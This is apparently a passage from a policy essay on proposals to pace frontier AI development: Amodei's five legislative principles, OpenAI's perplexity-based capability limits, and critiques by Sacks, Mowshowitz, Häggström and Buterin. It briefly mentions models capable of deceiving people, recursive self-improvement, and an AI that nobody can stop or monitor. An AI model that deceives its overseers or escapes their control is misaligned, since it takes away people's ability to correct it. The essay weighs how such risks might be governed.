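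Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so studying them to learn about such dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and Amodei believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier delay formula, he is claiming that D, the safety gained by waiting, used to be close to zero and is now large.

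Amodei followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details.

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
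2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Safety research is exempt.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

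The waiting period is meant for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models. Suppose the first new model takes 180 days to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total development time would never exceed 360 days, so in theory an unlimited number of models could appear within a year. A 60-day wait after each model would limit this to about six a year. The rule would therefore make a large difference only if development became very fast.

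Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days between models, which would still allow up to 26 a year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman worry that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became much too clever for them to understand. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards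 before passing each one. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

To measure capability, they suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model predicts text by giving a probability p to each possible next word (or part of a word). Its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p),

where the average covers the words that actually came next. If a model gave one of those words a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower figure means better predictions.

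Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It relies on an agreement among laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI complains that it already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and an agreement that nobody checks would leave it with the same problem.

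### Too strict or too weak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar accusation against Amodei's plan. He argues that if rules are made for companies that can afford large legal teams, the current leaders will write them and the rules will shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

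The exemption for smaller companies partly answers this accusation, since a start-up wouldn't need the lawyers on its first day. But it would need them as soon as it became good enough to threaten the leaders, which is when the leaders' advantage would matter most. The accusation is therefore a reason to look closely at how a law treats newcomers. It doesn't show that the danger is small, and a company can profit from a rule that people also need.

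Some safety researchers also fear capture, but they expect it to make the rules too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

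Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that the rules would have much force. He expects companies to find ways around any required risk report, and says the evaluators now working inside laboratories haven't received the full access they were promised. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

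Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic would slow down too little. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September essay to a promise to slow to 50. After reading Amodei's sequel, he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait after each would delay that AI by only 84 days.

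By the same reckoning, the waits that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he thinks researchers could use well. How much a delay reduces the risk depends on how fast the research goes. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, so at that rate 84 days would remove a quarter of a point. At the rate Bostrom assumes for the first months after AGI arrives, 84 days would remove about a quarter of the entire risk. Häggström doesn't estimate the rate, but he could reply that someone who has no idea how fast the research will go shouldn't be moving towards AGI at all.

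Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something close to what he wants. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI until federal rules were in place. Someone who wanted fast progress in medicine and energy could support the ban as an extreme case of differential development if she thought superintelligence wasn't necessary for that progress. She would find the pause harder to accept because it would also delay systems that might help.

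### Is this still acceleration?

When Altman announced his proposal, he wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." Whether a paced policy counts as acceleration depends partly on the comparison. Suppose that AI now improves at four times its 2023 speed, and that waiting periods would cut this to three times. That would be acceleration compared with 2023, but a slowdown compared with progress without limits. Amodei says that progress will still seem fast.

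A useful way to classify these positions is to ask what would make each person change speed. Buterin and Altman both want technology to advance quickly but can name conditions under which part of it should wait, so they fit the risk-weighing version of accelerationism. Amodei probably does too, though he is currently arguing for less speed. None of the three supports the unconditional version.

Many accelerationists distrust the conditions because they expect them to become permanent. An official who approves a system that causes a disaster may lose her job, but if she blocks one that would have cured a disease, the patients will never know what they missed. She therefore has good reason to keep saying no. A proposal's details can make this worse. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and the passage Häggström quotes contains no provision for shortening it.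 OpenAI's limits are supposed to loosen over time, but only if somebody agrees that the safeguards are good enough.

This serious harm belongs in the calculation. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points, but would have a 5% chance of turning into permanent stagnation that destroys half the value of the future. The expected loss from stagnation equals 2.5 points of extinction risk, so the pause isn't worth it. If the chance of permanent stagnation is only 1%, the loss falls to half a point and the pause is clearly worthwhile. The lower figure seems more plausible for an ordinary law, which a later government can repeal. Lawmakers could reduce the chance further by making restrictions expire unless they vote to renew them. The biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974 agreed to resume most of them within a year.

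Concentrated power may be harder to undo. Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which the more careful AI companies race ahead, pause just before their systems become truly dangerous, and use their lead to make those systems safe. Bostrom's policy of moving quickly and then pausing is similar. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, because both rest on the belief that we are the good guys and must therefore get there first. He wants people to follow rules that would still work well if everybody followed them. Any laboratory can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they will all race.

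EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) attributes to Buterin an alternative that would leave no single company in charge. It combines open access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the defences would have to be ready before the release of any model that could overwhelm them.
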